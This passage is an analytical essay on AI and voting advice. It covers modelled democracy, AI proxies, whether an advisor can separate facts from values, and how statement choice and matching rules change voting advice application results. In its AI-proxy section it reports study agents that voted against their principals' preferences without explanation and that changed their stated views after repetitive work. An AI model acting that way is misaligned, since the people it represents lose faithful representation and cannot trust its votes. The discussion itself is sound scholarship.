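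Erikson adds that chatbots could make advice more available to young people. This is less persuasive, because young people already use VAAs more than older people do. Chatbots most need to close the gaps in education and political interest. Asking simple questions in private could well help people who feel embarrassed by how little they know, but not those who have no questions to ask.

### Modelled democracy

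An alternative is to correct for ignorance after people have voted, whether or not they asked for help. Ahlstrom-Vij (2022), in *The case for modelled democracy*, would replace the ballot with an interview about each citizen's preferences, demographic characteristics and political knowledge. As in the rent-freeze example, a model would then estimate her informed vote, usually by logistic regression:

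ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + bK + cX

Here p is the probability that a voter supports an option, K is her knowledge score and X stands for her other characteristics. Statisticians estimate a, b and c from everyone's answers. Suppose a voter's p is 40%, b is 0.5 and a perfect score would raise her K by one. With a perfect score, the left-hand side rises from about −0.41 to 0.09, which makes p about 52%. The count then treats her as 0.52 of a vote for the option and 0.48 against it.

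Ahlstrom-Vij tried this on Britain's 2016 referendum on EU membership, using a survey of 2,194 people. Remain had 49.4% support in the sample, and the model raised this to 54.5%. The estimate was 55.7% when he left out party identity and union membership, and 51.9% when he added a measure of authoritarian attitudes. Remain won each time, but its share varied by 3.8 percentage points depending on which characteristics he included. That is twice the 1.9 points by which Remain, with 48.1%, fell short of half the vote in the actual referendum.

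"Fully informed" here also means only a perfect score on four questions. The survey had six knowledge questions, but Ahlstrom-Vij dropped two for being too easy. He replies that people who do well on short quizzes tend to know a lot about politics generally.

The great advantage of replacing votes with estimates, compared with giving advice, is that nobody has to seek help, believe it or change her mind. But citizens lose their own votes in an important sense. Two people with the same characteristics contribute the same fractions to the result even if one chose Remain and the other Leave. An estimate would replace a Leave voter's choice even if she answered every question correctly. Her answers help shape the model as much as anyone else's, but she can't identify her own vote in the count.

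Ahlstrom-Vij thinks the model serves people's real preferences. Imagine a man who supports a cut in immigration because he wrongly believes it will help the economy. When he discovers his mistake, he regrets his support for the policy more than a stranger's. Ahlstrom-Vij argues that this makes sense only if the man had acted against what he really preferred, and that our real preferences are therefore the ones we would have if we were informed. This is a good reason to help the man discover his mistake before he votes, as an advisor might. It is a weaker reason to adjust his vote afterwards, because the model shows only how better-informed people like him tend to vote, not whether he made that mistake.

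Ahlstrom-Vij would average the results of several reasonable models to limit the effect of unmeasured differences, and he points out that no electoral system could meet a demand for certainty. That is fair, but officials can't settle a dispute about which characteristics belong in a model by counting again, as they can with a dispute about ballots.

Even people who would never adopt modelled democracy can use such simulations to estimate how much perfect advice could change. Ahlstrom-Vij cites studies in which full information would not have changed the outcome of any of six American presidential elections, but would probably have changed the outcome of one of six Canadian elections and two of six Swedish ones. In a Danish election, doubling voters' knowledge would have almost doubled support for the Conservatives without changing which coalition took power. Parties might also offer different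 policies to a better-informed electorate, so the effects could grow over time. In any single election, though, good advice seems more likely to change the parties' relative strength than to change the government.

### AI proxies

An AI proxy would save the citizen even more work by voting for her. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025), an excerpt from the book *Rewiring Democracy*, describes a system that learns a citizen's views from her past votes and conversations. It votes when it is confident of her position and asks her when it isn't. Ballots could then contain hundreds of questions, with more than two options for each, and people who rarely vote now would have as much say as the rest. Collins imagines AI representatives also writing the laws, so that citizens would no longer have to choose from options that politicians had drawn up. An advisor offers none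 of these benefits, because the voter still has to find time to decide.

Early proxies have been unreliable. *Training AI to Govern for Us* (Hall, Fleming and Mayhew, 2026) describes an exercise in which 30 Stanford undergraduates voted on ten shareholder proposals without knowing why, and later trained AI agents by discussing their views with them. The agents matched their students' votes 62% of the time, compared with 50% for coin tosses. Two agents matched all ten votes. One of their students had asked for difficult questions on subjects they hadn't yet covered, and the other had told his agent to argue with him. This fits Collins's view that a conversation can reveal more than a questionnaire, although two successes can't show that the technique was responsible. The agents ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and stronger models might do better.

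The agents then entered a mock legislature, where they could trade votes for tokens and the students could not overrule them. One agent voted against all of its student's preferences and gave no clear reason. In *Building Political Superintelligence*, Hall adds that agents can change their stated political views after repetitive work, and that small changes in a proposal's wording can reverse their recommendations. He also doubts that a proxy would faithfully pursue a complaint against the company that controls it.

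A voter can ignore an advisor that misjudges what she wants, but a proxy's mistakes are counted as votes, and at the students' rate they would affect nearly four votes in ten. AI Frontiers suggests letting each person choose how often her proxy consults her. More consultation should reduce mistakes, but it also brings back the work the proxy was supposed to save. With enough consultation, she is again deciding for herself with an advisor's help.

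Even a perfect proxy would have drawbacks. People form their political views partly by discussing and defending them, and someone who leaves this to a machine may come to accept its account of what she thinks. She could also remain as ignorant as before. An epistocrat who cares only about the quality of government might not mind. But if Giavazzi is right that voters owe one another an informed judgement, the voter would still fail in that duty, however well her proxy voted.

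## The case against AI advice as a cure for ignorance

Chatbots get facts about parties wrong. Better software could in principle fix that, but several objections to AI voting advice would remain even if all of it were accurate. Some are about the voter's own opinions, which may rest on mistakes, and others are about what citizens are supposed to do when they vote.

### Respecting or correcting a mistaken preference

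Ruth, an imaginary American voter, worries most about the cost of living. She wants higher tariffs because she believes they lower prices. One candidate promises a 10% tariff on imports and the other opposes it. Ruth asks an AI advisor which candidate suits her.

Most Americans don't share her belief, but some do. In an April 2025 survey, shortly after President Trump announced sweeping new tariffs, 94% of Democrats but only 68% of Republicans expected the tariffs to raise inflation (Jo, 2026, *How Americans Read Tariff Policy*). In a later poll by the news service The Center Square, 12% of voters thought that foreign countries mainly paid for tariffs, while 42% said American consumers did.

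The evidence is against Ruth. Jo cites research on the 2018–2019 trade dispute with China, when a 10% tariff raised import prices by roughly 9.4%. At that rate, an importer who used to pay $500 for a washing machine would pay about $547. The Council on Foreign Relations cites a Yale Budget Lab estimate that the tariffs in force in January 2026 would raise food prices by 1.4%, or by 1.2% once people and firms had adjusted. A family that spends $10,000 a year on food would pay about $140 more a year at first, and about $120 more after the adjustment.

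An advisor that takes Ruth's preference as given will send her to the pro-tariff candidate. The measure of voter-party congruence that Atkinson and Saproza use would even count this as a success:

congruence = −(w₁|x₁ − z₁| + w₂|x₂ − z₂| + …)

For each issue, x is the voter's position on a scale from 1 to 11, z is the party's position, and w is the issue's importance to the voter, from 1 to 5. Perfect agreement gives a score of zero. The study didn't cover tariffs, but suppose Ruth stands at 10 on them and gives the issue an importance of 5, while the pro-tariff candidate stands at 9 and the opponent at 3. Her congruence is −5 with the pro-tariff candidate and −35 with the opponent. If she learned what tariffs do to prices and moved to 3, the scores would become −30 and 0. Before she learned this, the advisor would have matched her almost perfectly with the candidate who would raise the prices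 she wants to bring down.

Suppose instead that the advisor corrects her first, and she switches. That seems a clear improvement in one vote. But an advisor that did this for millions of people, on immigration and rent control as well as tariffs, would move elections towards the views of whoever decides what counts as an error. Caplan's comparison of economists with the public suggests that the list of errors could be long. This would give informed people more influence over elections, as epistocrats want, without changing who may vote.

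The best reply is that influence differs from authority, as in Estlund's example of the nutritionist. Ruth can dispute what the advisor tells her, ask someone else, or vote for tariffs anyway, whereas a voter exam might leave her without a vote. This answers the charge that correction is epistocracy, but the influence could still be harmful, especially if Ruth doesn't notice it.

### Can an advisor separate facts from values?

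Hall wants the advisor to correct facts and leave values to the voter, and Ruth's case seems ideal for this. She values lower prices. The claim that tariffs bring them is factual, so correcting it helps her get what she wants.

Deciding what else she should hear is harder. *Can Evidence-Based Information Shift Preferences Towards Trade Policy?* (Alfaro, Chen and Chor, 2023) tested four short research summaries on about 18,000 Americans between 2018 and 2022. One explained that imports from China had hurt manufacturing workers, and another that the same imports had led America to specialise in services, which increased the total number of jobs. The third was about imports lowering prices, and the fourth about recent tariffs raising them. All four can be true, but people who read about the manufacturing workers became more likely to favour protection. If the advisor tells Ruth only about prices,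 it leaves out the best argument for her policy, but if it mentions those workers, it may give her a new reason to support tariffs just as she loses the old one.

*Machine Advisors*, a paper by the philosopher Špecián (2024) on AI advice to democratic assemblies, argues against judging advice by accuracy alone. Advisers also have to decide which views deserve priority and how to present them to non-experts, and both decisions involve values.

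Some apparently factual statements also contain a value judgement. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) examines how well chatbots correct economic misconceptions. It lists as a misconception the claim that trade deficits are "bad" because factories shrink and jobs leave. The opposing statement is that they "aren't automatically bad", since they can mean lower prices and more investment. How many jobs leave is a factual question, but whether cheaper televisions make up for a closed steelworks is a value judgement, so someone could know all the relevant economics and still call the deficit bad.

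Ruth's stated reason may not be her only reason, either. Alfaro and colleagues found that telling people that tariffs had raised prices made them *more* likely to want limits on imports. The two summaries about the benefits of trade had the same effect. The shift was between a sixth and a third as large as the existing gap between Republicans and independents. Misunderstanding probably doesn't explain it, since participants could on average recall whether they had read about jobs or prices. This backfire concerns which policy people want, whereas the one Nyhan and Reifler reported concerns whether people believe a false claim.

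Alfaro and colleagues think many Republicans held more tightly to their party's position when the evidence went against it. That fits the research on partisan reasoning that Gibbons discusses. But participants who wanted import limits agreed most strongly with two explanations for their choice, competition for American jobs and concern about countries like China. If Ruth shares those concerns, she could accept the correction about prices and still reasonably support tariffs.

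Jo reports a similar experiment from 2025. Evidence about import prices raised people's inflation forecasts by about half a percentage point, but none of the evidence had much effect on their support for the policy or the government. Democrats revised their inflation forecasts more than Republicans did, so the partisan gap widened. The gap in unemployment forecasts narrowed somewhat, because Republicans became more pessimistic after reading about jobs lost to other countries' retaliation.

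These results make a correcting advisor less likely to decide elections, but also less likely to cure ignorance. A conversation might work better than a short printed summary, because a chatbot could respond to Ruth's concerns about jobs and China. In the study by Alfaro and colleagues, the backfire was also weaker among people who spent longer reading about the benefits of trade, though it didn't reverse. But the chatbot would also need Ruth's trust. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* found that people are harder to persuade when they think a chatbot is politically biased.

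A neutral advisor might earn that trust from both sides, but *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) argues that complete neutrality is unattainable even in theory, since the ideal itself favours values such as tolerance and civility, and staying silent can also help one side. It recommends approximations instead. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025) offers a possible one. Under its definition, an answer is neutral if the same percentage of people on each side would say it fairly includes their perspective, and that percentage is as high as possible.

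This is a good test of whether an advisor has described a dispute about values fairly, and researchers could apply it with an ordinary survey. It works less well for facts. Suppose 90% of tariff opponents and 50% of tariff supporters approve of a plain statement that tariffs raise prices, while 60% of each group approve of a vaguer answer. The rule favours the vaguer answer, which would leave Ruth's mistake uncorrected.

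Separating facts from values therefore reduces the dilemma but does not remove it. An advisor could correct only the beliefs a voter gives as her reasons, tell her the best remaining arguments for the policy she favors, and let her decide. Its makers would still have power over which issues, parties and facts voters consider, known as agenda-setting power. Newspaper editors also have this power, and few people consider them rulers because of it.

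### More than a match on policy

Even if Ruth's opinions were well founded, voting well might take more than matching them to a candidate. Anderson and Fossen (2014) argue in *What's the Point of Voting Advice Applications?* that VAAs reflect one side of a dispute about what democracy is. Most are built on the assumption that users already know which policies they want and lack only information about the parties. Anderson and Fossen trace this assumption to the social choice conception of democracy, in which an election is a way of adding up people's preferences.

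Deliberative democrats think that citizens should form their preferences by exchanging reasons and considering other people's points of view. On this account, Ruth should consider both her own shopping bill and the farmer who loses export sales when other countries retaliate, and she may want something different afterwards. VAA developers may even have a reason not to encourage this. *Voting Advice Applications and Political Theory* points out that some of the tools double as opinion polls, and users who change their minds while answering would spoil the data.

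Agonistic theorists, who see democracy as a continuing contest over its own rules and agenda, worry instead that citizens too readily accept the choices on offer. A tool built around the main parties' disputes may encourage this. *Electoral Dioramas* (Fossen and van den Brink, 2015) describes how a Dutch anarchist collective answered StemWijzer in 2006 with a rival called "stemijzer", or "voting crowbar", which included questions on subjects the mainstream tools had left out, such as NATO membership and free public transport.

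The matching model also treats politicians as delegates, whose job is to carry out their voters' wishes. If they are trustees, who use their own judgement on behalf of the public, their competence, honesty and past conduct matter at least as much as their promises. A war or a pandemic may raise questions that no manifesto covered. Atkinson and Saproza acknowledge that their three policy questions could not capture the damage that the FDP, a German liberal party, suffered from its time in the previous governing coalition.

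Coalitions can make the best match a poor choice. StemWijzer's rule ranked Party B first for Ines and A second. Suppose B can govern only with C, and they agree to follow C on housing and migration and B on VAT. The government will then build no more public housing, admit fewer migrants and leave VAT where it is. Ines wanted the opposite on all three, so a government that includes her best match scores zero. If A could have governed alone, it would have scored two points out of four.

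Fossen and van den Brink compare a VAA to a diorama, a model scene in a box, because its maker chooses what to put in it. A user who takes it for a mirror of the political landscape may not notice that someone has decided for her what the election is about. As a possible remedy, they say developers can build tools that compare parties' political style or past performance, and can tell users what each tool leaves out.

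A chatbot can go further because users set the questions. In Astral Codex Ten's *Use AI This Election*, a Californian describes using Claude to prepare for the June 2026 primary. He named three political writers whose judgement he liked. For every office on his ballot, he asked for the candidates' biographies, policies and endorsements, the most important differences between them, and advice. Developers can also add some deliberation to ordinary VAAs. In *Stimulating deliberative democracy through Voting Advice Applications*, Kamoen and Liebrecht (2026) studied how summaries of the arguments affected the number of users who chose an answer that took neither side and what users thought of the tool.

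The objection is therefore much stronger against a questionnaire than against an advisor that can discuss anything. But the Californian already knew what to ask. A voter who has never thought about coalitions will not ask about them, so the advisor would have to raise the subject. Its makers, like those of a questionnaire, would then have to decide what the election is about.

### Trusting advice one cannot check

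Suppose the advisor is reliable but Ruth can't judge its arguments, so she votes as it recommends. Brennan's example of Sally and her clever sister suggests that Ruth could still be competent if she has good reason to trust the advisor, which makes her choice of advisor very important.

Suppose Ruth would pick the better of two candidates 55% of the time on her own. Half of the advisors she could consult are right 75% of the time. The other half are right only 40% of the time, because a campaign has influenced them. If she chooses an advisor at random and follows its advice, she will be right 57.5% of the time, hardly better than if she had decided alone. If she can tell the advisors apart well enough to choose a good one four times out of five, this rises to 68%. She therefore needs some way to tell good advisors from bad ones, even if she doesn't need to understand their advice.

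Špecián notes that lay people are not very good at judging expertise. They rely on signs such as certificates and the reputation of the media outlet that quotes an expert, and people who spread disinformation learn to imitate the signs that work. Kogelmann objected to epistocracy because the state could not identify competent voters. An uninformed voter who has to find a competent advisor faces a similar problem with fewer resources than the state.

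Voters have long made up for their ignorance by following a friend, a union or a party. A voter knows how her friend's earlier judgements turned out, and the friend knows her circumstances. A party puts its name on the ballot and may lose votes if it disappoints. A union's obvious bias can be useful. A steelworker learns little when her union endorses a supporter of steel tariffs, since it nearly always would. If it opposes one, she has good reason to think something is badly wrong with that candidate.

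Ruth has much less to judge an AI advisor by. Atkinson and Saproza think it is almost impossible to trace how the values developers build into a model affect which party it recommends, so she can't allow for its bias as she can for a union's. Its tone doesn't help her either, because a chatbot sounds no less confident when it makes something up.

The older guides also have faults. Atkinson and Saproza note that voters' ties to parties and social groups have loosened, which makes group membership a weaker guide to how to vote. Human experts may have funders to please, careers to protect and colleagues who expect agreement. Špecián argues that AI advisers, though not neutral, at least lack personal ambitions and conflicts of interest. That is true of the software, but the company that trains it may have both.

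He suggests making AI advisers debate one another and write dissenting opinions, and he expects discussion and majority voting to catch many of their errors. But his proposal is for assemblies, whose members can question one another before they vote, and he leaves general elections aside. Ruth would have to do some of this checking herself. She could consult chatbots from two companies and ask each for the strongest case against its own recommendation. If she is a nurse, she could ask them about hospital staffing, where she can recognise a bad answer, before relying on their advice about tariffs. Good answers on one subject don't guarantee good answers on another, but people judge their friends' reliability on the same kind of evidence.

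Advice can also make people more confident in their vote without making them more competent to cast it. Anderson and Fossen cite Brennan's view that people should vote only for what they "justifiably perceive" to serve the common good. A clear recommendation might persuade someone who would otherwise have stayed at home to vote, without giving her good reason to believe her choice serves the common good. When Anderson and Fossen wrote their chapter, they knew of no study showing that using a voting advice application made the same person both more likely to vote and better informed.

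Even a voter who is right to trust her advisor may not know what she has voted for. If an election is supposed to authorise a government to act in citizens' names, citizens arguably need some idea of what it will do. But people who always vote for the same party often have little idea either, and hardly anyone thinks this invalidates their votes. An advisor can explain in a few sentences the candidate's main plans and the best argument against him, and a voter who reads them before following the recommendation knows more than many loyal party supporters.

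### Self-rule as a shared achievement

If voting matters only because it produces good government, AI might one day be a better way to produce it. *The Perfect Politician* (2024) points out that leading views in political philosophy suggest democracy may become obsolete if AI can secure better political outcomes. Anyone troubled by this needs a reason to value democracy apart from its results.

Anderson and Fossen describe some theories in which elections are valuable because they provide stability or a fair procedure. Voters need less competence under these theories than under those in which elections are valuable because they produce better laws. Voter ignorance is therefore a smaller problem under these theories, and an AI advisor has less to contribute.

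A fair procedure is especially important when people disagree deeply and some have much more power than others. Suppose a town is divided over a new housing estate, and the council asks a language model to summarise residents' opinions and predict what each of them would choose. Landowners who dislike the summary can hire consultants to challenge it, while tenants may not know it exists. A vote gives both groups a procedure they can understand and a count they can check. The need for such a procedure is a strong objection to AI proxies and modelled democracy, which would replace the ballot with a prediction, but a much weaker objection to advice. A chatbot that explained the plan to tenants and helped them question the council would make the contest more equal while leaving the decision to the vote.

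In *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy*, Donahue (2025) considers rule by an AI that is more likely to make correct decisions than any human or group of humans, and argues that the most popular objections to epistocracy don't apply to it. The demographic objection to voter exams, for example, seems not to apply because it is about some citizens gaining power over others, and under AI rule no citizens would have that power. Donahue's own objection appeals to another kind of value. He argues that every form of epistocracy would deny a people an adequate opportunity to build up a record of meaningful moral achievement together.

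The most serious difficulty for Donahue's argument is that citizens may benefit from making great decisions themselves, but wrong or late decisions harm people, whom Brennan's competence principle is meant to protect. A country that abolishes slavery after decades of campaigning has achieved something it would not have achieved if a machine had ordered abolition. But the machine might have ordered it decades earlier, and enslaved people would surely have preferred that.

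Donahue's objection also applies less directly to advisors than to AI rulers, because citizens who take advice still decide, just as a climber who hires a guide still climbs the mountain unless the guide carries them to the top. If most voters copied a recommendation without reading the reasons, the result would be close to AI rule. If the advisor instead helped more voters understand the choice and argue about it, they might have a better claim to the achievement than an electorate that voted in ignorance.

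A *shared* achievement also needs citizens to do some of their thinking together. Participatory democrats such as Carole Pateman, whom Anderson and Fossen discuss, already regard voting as a very limited form of participation, because people do it alone and have no say in what is on the ballot. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that scholars of AI and democracy should pay more attention to lasting publics and how they shape collective behaviour. If Ruth changes her mind about tariffs at a union meeting, her colleagues hear the argument too and can answer it, but they may never hear about it if she changes her mind while talking to a chatbot. Newspaper readers also read alone, but they can discuss the same article the next day, whereas each chatbot user has had a different conversation.

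## How question choice and matching rules change the advice

Anyone who builds a voting advisor has to decide what the election is about, and when the advisor is a questionnaire, researchers can measure how much that decision matters. The makers of a voting advice application (VAA) choose the statements, record where the parties stand, collect users' answers and priorities, calculate how well each party fits, and display the result. Reasonable people could choose differently at every step, and many of the alternatives would put another party first. The makers face these choices even when they don't use AI. *Voting Advice Applications* (Garzia, Marschall and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 80 countries have had at least one VAA.

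### Choosing the statements

Makers of voting advice tools usually begin with a long list of statements and shorten it. They look for statements that cover a wide range of important issues and on which the parties disagree. Some let the parties veto a statement or negotiate its wording. But according to *Voting Aid Applications and the Effect of Statement Selection* (Walgrave, Nuytemans and Pepermans, 2009), they don't systematically check which parties the final selection would favour.

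Walgrave and two colleagues ran such a check on Doe De Stemtest, a Belgian VAA that used 36 statements for the 2007 general election. Political scientists from four universities had first drawn up a shortlist of 50, including "High pensions should be taxed more", and a random sample of 1,000 Belgians answered all 50. There are about 937 billion ways to choose 36 statements from 50. Walgrave's team had a computer pick 500,000 of these selections at random and work out which party would come first for each person in the sample under each selection.

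The Christian democratic alliance came first for 5% to 32% of people, depending on the selection of questions, even though the voters' opinions and the parties' positions stayed the same. The range was 0.3% to 23% for the liberals and 4% to 26% for the far-right Vlaams Belang.

These are the extremes of half a million attempts, so they exaggerate what would normally happen. The Christian democrats' share averaged 16% and followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4.1 percentage points, so about two-thirds of the selections would have given them between 12% and 20%. Two teams working in good faith could easily end up at opposite ends of that range, which is a large difference for a tool with hundreds of thousands of users. The results varied more when the researchers gave extra weight to the issues each party emphasised in its manifesto, although most of the increase was in the liberals'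 share.

The shortlist itself may also have favoured some parties. Averaged over all the selections, the socialist alliance came first for 39% of people, but it won only 16.3% of the vote in 2007. The Christian democrats won 29.6%, nearly twice their average share of the advice. These gaps don't prove the statements were biased, because people also vote for reasons other than policy. Some researchers have nevertheless judged VAAs by how closely their advice matches real election results. That standard is hard to accept for anyone who worries that votes rest on ignorance, because advice that matched those votes would reflect the same ignorance.

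*A perfect match?* (Lefevere and Walgrave, 2014) instead measures how often a tool matches voters with the parties closest to them on a left-right scale, and finds that the Belgian test's results broadly resemble this standard. But a voter who cares mostly about animal welfare or Flemish independence might reasonably want a different result. Without an agreed standard, researchers can show that one selection of statements favours a party more than other selections do, but not that it does so unfairly.

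The wording of a statement matters as well as its subject. People may answer inconsistently when a statement proposes forbidding something instead of allowing it, even though they only need to reverse their answer. *Positive vs. Negative* (Holleman, Kamoen and Krouwel, 2016) found such effects especially among less politically sophisticated users. Epistocrats worry most about these users, who get advice that depends more on phrasing than the advice other people get.

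### Placing the parties

StemWijzer and Wahl-O-Mat ask the parties for their positions. Other tools derive positions from manifestos and other official documents, and sometimes political scientists estimate what a party would say. These methods can produce different answers for the same statement. In the German election of 2025, the Greens answered "agree" to a Wahl-O-Mat statement about the EU's higher tariffs on Chinese electric cars. According to an appendix by TU Dortmund (2025), an AI tool that worked from party documents found no clear position either way. In their explanation, the Greens supported the European Commission in its negotiations with China but called tariffs a last resort, so "agree" was a rather crude summary of their view.

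Asking parties for their positions makes each one responsible for its answers, and voters can hold it to them. However, parties can also answer tactically. Ramonaite (2010), in *Voting Advice Applications in Lithuania*, studied Manobalsas, a tool that three universities developed for Lithuania's 2008 parliamentary election. A party without a consistent programme did remarkably well in it. Ramonaite concludes that parties might be able to manipulate the results by adopting popular positions that don't form a coherent ideology.

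In a hypothetical electorate of 100 voters, 49 want both lower taxes and higher pensions, 21 want only lower taxes, 21 want only higher pensions, and nine want neither. A right-wing party supports the tax cut and opposes the pension increase, a left-wing party does the reverse, and a third party supports both. The questionnaire covers both policies but not how to fund them. If the tool counts agreements, it ranks the third party first for 49 voters and each of the other parties first for 21. The remaining nine voters get a tie between left and right.

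Manipulation is hard to tell from honest agreement, though. A party that sincerely shares the average voter's opinions should do well in a matching tool, and the Lithuanian case shows only that a flexible party has an advantage. The advantage is objectionable if the party doesn't mean its answers or couldn't carry them all out. The tools' makers can compare the answers with manifestos and parliamentary votes, but a new party may have neither. Chatbots that read party websites give campaigns a similar incentive to write what the software will favour.

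### Recording the user's answers

Tools also differ in the response options they offer. *Response Scales in Voting Advice Applications* (Rosema and Louwerse, 2016) describes examples ranging from a choice between "in favour" and "against" to a slider with 101 positions. Kieskompas, StemWijzer's main Dutch competitor, offers five answers, while StemWijzer offers three. In 2011 the Swiss Smartvote offered four, with no neutral option, and asked users to rate the importance of each statement on a separate five-point scale.

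Rosema and Louwerse tested the effect with data from De Stem Van, a tool for the 2014 Dutch local elections that used the slider. They converted the answers of 7,318 users in three cities, and those of the parties, to shorter scales and recalculated the matches. With 11 positions, 89% of users kept the same party in first place. The share fell to 73% with five positions, 64% with three and 49% with two.

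The rest of the ranking was more stable. Parties' scores on the five-point scale correlated at 0.95 with their scores on the original one, so most of the changes probably involved parties that were already close together. Rosema and Louwerse therefore recommend showing users a ranked list without drawing attention to a single best match. Their method may understate the effect of the scale, because people who see only two buttons might not choose the answer a computer would get by rounding their slider positions.

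### Three ways to match the same answers

Once the answers are in, the tool needs a matching rule, the formula that turns them into a ranking. Let x be the voter's answer to a statement and z the party's. The three basic rules are:

agreements = the number of statements on which x = z

city-block distance = |x₁ − z₁| + |x₂ − z₂| + …

Euclidean distance = √((x₁ − z₁)² + (x₂ − z₂)² + …)

Depending on the matching rule, the best match is the party with the most agreements with the voter or the shortest distance from them. City-block distance adds up the gaps between the voter's and the party's answers. Euclidean distance is the straight line between their positions, and because it squares the gaps, it counts one large disagreement more heavily than several small ones with the same total.

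Marta, an imaginary voter, answers three statements on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Marta | Party A | Party B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the motorway speed limit | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Subsidise the regional airport | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Keep the district hospital open | 5 | 1 | 4 |

Party A matches her answer exactly on two questions and Party B on none, so A wins if exact agreements are counted. But A is four points away from her on the hospital, while B is one point away on every question. B is therefore closer to her by both city-block distance (3 against 4) and Euclidean distance (about 1.7 against 4).

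Suppose Marta marks the speed limit and the airport as important, and the tool counts them double. City-block distance weighted by importance, or salience, is the congruence measure from Atkinson and Saproza that matched Ruth with the pro-tariff candidate. A scores −(2 × 0 + 2 × 0 + 1 × 4) = −4, and B scores −(2 × 1 + 2 × 1 + 1 × 1) = −5. The score closer to zero is better, so A is back in first place. A would also have won if the makers had left out the hospital question.

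| | Agreements | City-block distance | Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | A wins, 2 to 0 | B wins, 3 to 4 | B wins, 1.7 to 4 |
| First two statements count double | A wins, 4 to 0 | A wins, 4 to 5 | B wins, 2.2 to 4 |
| Hospital statement dropped | A wins, 2 to 0 | A wins, 0 to 2 | A wins, 0 to 1.4 |

Overturning the Euclidean result takes heavier weighting. The weights here multiply the squared gaps, so A wins only if the first two statements count more than seven and a half times as much as the hospital statement.

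No rule is neutral between these parties, because each rests on an assumption about what disagreement means. Counting agreements gives B no more credit for "agree" on the hospital than it gives A for "strongly disagree", which seems wrong if Marta mainly wants the hospital to survive. This rule works even worse with long scales. On a 101-point slider, a party at 74 would get no credit with a voter at 75, and Rosema and Louwerse found that the advice became almost arbitrary. City-block distance avoids this problem but assumes that four slight differences are as bad as complete opposition on one issue.

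Both distance rules also assume that each point on the scale stands for a different policy. That assumption fits a question about the size of a tax better than one about a road, which the government either builds or doesn't. On the road question, a "4" may just mean weaker support than a "5". Under the directional model of voting, the tool would measure each answer from the neutral point, multiply the voter's figure by the party's, and add up the products. Marta's answers become −2, 0 and 2. Party A gets 4 + 0 − 4 = 0 and Party B gets 2 + 0 + 2 = 4, so B wins. Rosema and Louwerse cite research in which this model predicted people's party preferences slightly better than Euclidean distance did, but they point out that a VAA is not supposed to predict votes.

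Some tools combine the statements into a few dimensions, such as left-right and progressive-conservative, and place the user and the parties on a map. This makes the party system easier to grasp, but it can hide disagreements. Suppose a voter wants a wealth tax and opposes a higher minimum wage, while a party opposes the tax and wants the higher wage. Each has one left-wing and one right-wing opinion, so a simple average of the two statements puts both at the same point in the centre, although they disagree on both.

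In *The design effects of voting advice applications*, Louwerse and Rosema (2014) recalculated the matches of real StemWijzer users and found that a majority would have received different advice under another spatial model, a way of representing agreement as distance. The choice of method also strongly affected how often each party came first across all users. In an earlier version of the paper, Louwerse and Rosema write that StemWijzer relies on such a model for its calculations even though it shows no map.

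Real tools differ in several ways at once. Before the Dutch election of 2006, only 43% of people who used both StemWijzer and Kieskompas received the same advice, according to research that Walgrave and colleagues cite. StemWijzer recommended the Socialist Party to 28% of participants and Kieskompas to 12%. Walgrave and colleagues attribute the different advice mainly to the statements each tool used. But the tools also used different answer scales and matching rules, at least by 2012, so we can't tell from this comparison which difference changed the advice.

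### Which parties users see

A party can match a user's answers well and still not appear in the results. In September 2008, a Bavarian court stopped the state's edition of Wahl-O-Mat because it left out a small party, the ödp. The youth organisation that published it under licence had invited six parties, using the same criteria as every earlier edition, according to bpb's *Wahl-O-Mat zur Landtagswahl in Bayern 2008 durch Einstweilige Verfügung gestoppt* (2008).

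A better-known dispute concerned Wahl-O-Mat's result page, which during the 2019 European election campaign let users compare their answers with at most eight parties at a time. Volt Deutschland, a small pro-European party, sued, and on 20 May a court in Cologne banned the tool until bpb revised it, as DW's *German court bans popular voting advice app* (2019) reported. The judges held that the limit disadvantaged smaller and less familiar parties and violated their constitutional right to equal opportunities. Users will probably pick parties they have heard of, so they may never see an unknown party that agrees with them on nearly everything.

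The agency had maintained that the software could not technically include significantly more parties, but the court found this "not sufficiently credible", according to DW. A month later the agency gave a different explanation in a reply to a freedom-of-information request, bpb's *Auskunft nach dem Informationsfreiheitsgesetz (IFG)* (2019). It said that by "technical" it had meant the educational concept, not the programming. It said it had designed the tool as a series of steps to get users to engage with the parties, and wanted to offer information, not voting advice.

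By then, Volt and the agency had reached a court settlement, and the agency had committed to changing the tool. The current result page has a bar for each party. The old design made users choose parties before seeing which ones agreed with them. The agency reasonably worried that a long list may overwhelm users, but a tool can start with a long list and let them narrow it down after they have seen their results.

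### What published methods can fix

Volt could challenge the limit because anyone could see it. VAA makers usually publish their methods, which lets outsiders repeat the calculation, criticise a formula and catch mistakes. A party can object that the tool has recorded its position wrongly, and a user can check why one party outranked another. Much of the research on the weaknesses of VAAs depends on this openness.

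Marta would still learn little from a published formula unless someone told her that another reasonable formula would reverse her result. She also can't see the statements the makers rejected. Walgrave and colleagues could study them only because they had the shortlist and a survey that covered all of it. Makers may also not fully explain their design. *Spatial models in voting advice applications* (Otjes and Louwerse, 2014) found that makers of map-based tools justified the underlying model only in very general terms.

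Publication may even make tactical answers easier. If a party knows that a tool uses distances on a five-point scale, it can answer "neutral" to everything and never be more than two points from any user on any statement. The people best qualified to check the methods also aren't always independent. Walgrave and colleagues admit that political scientists are in an awkward position because many help to build these tools. The Düsseldorf researchers who regretted the Cologne court's decision to stop Wahl-O-Mat were also involved in developing the tool, according to *Düsseldorf* on the local news site Ddorf-Aktuell.

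Makers could help Marta more by showing her how easily her result could change. The tool could run her answers through several matching rules and tell her that A fits better if exact agreement matters most to her, and B if she wants to avoid a party that strongly opposes her on the hospital. Garzia and colleagues describe something similar for users who skip questions, an algorithm that estimates how likely a recommendation is to stay the same if the user answers the rest. Such a warning would make the advice less satisfying, but Marta would know which of her priorities to think about.

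### What a chatbot decides unseen

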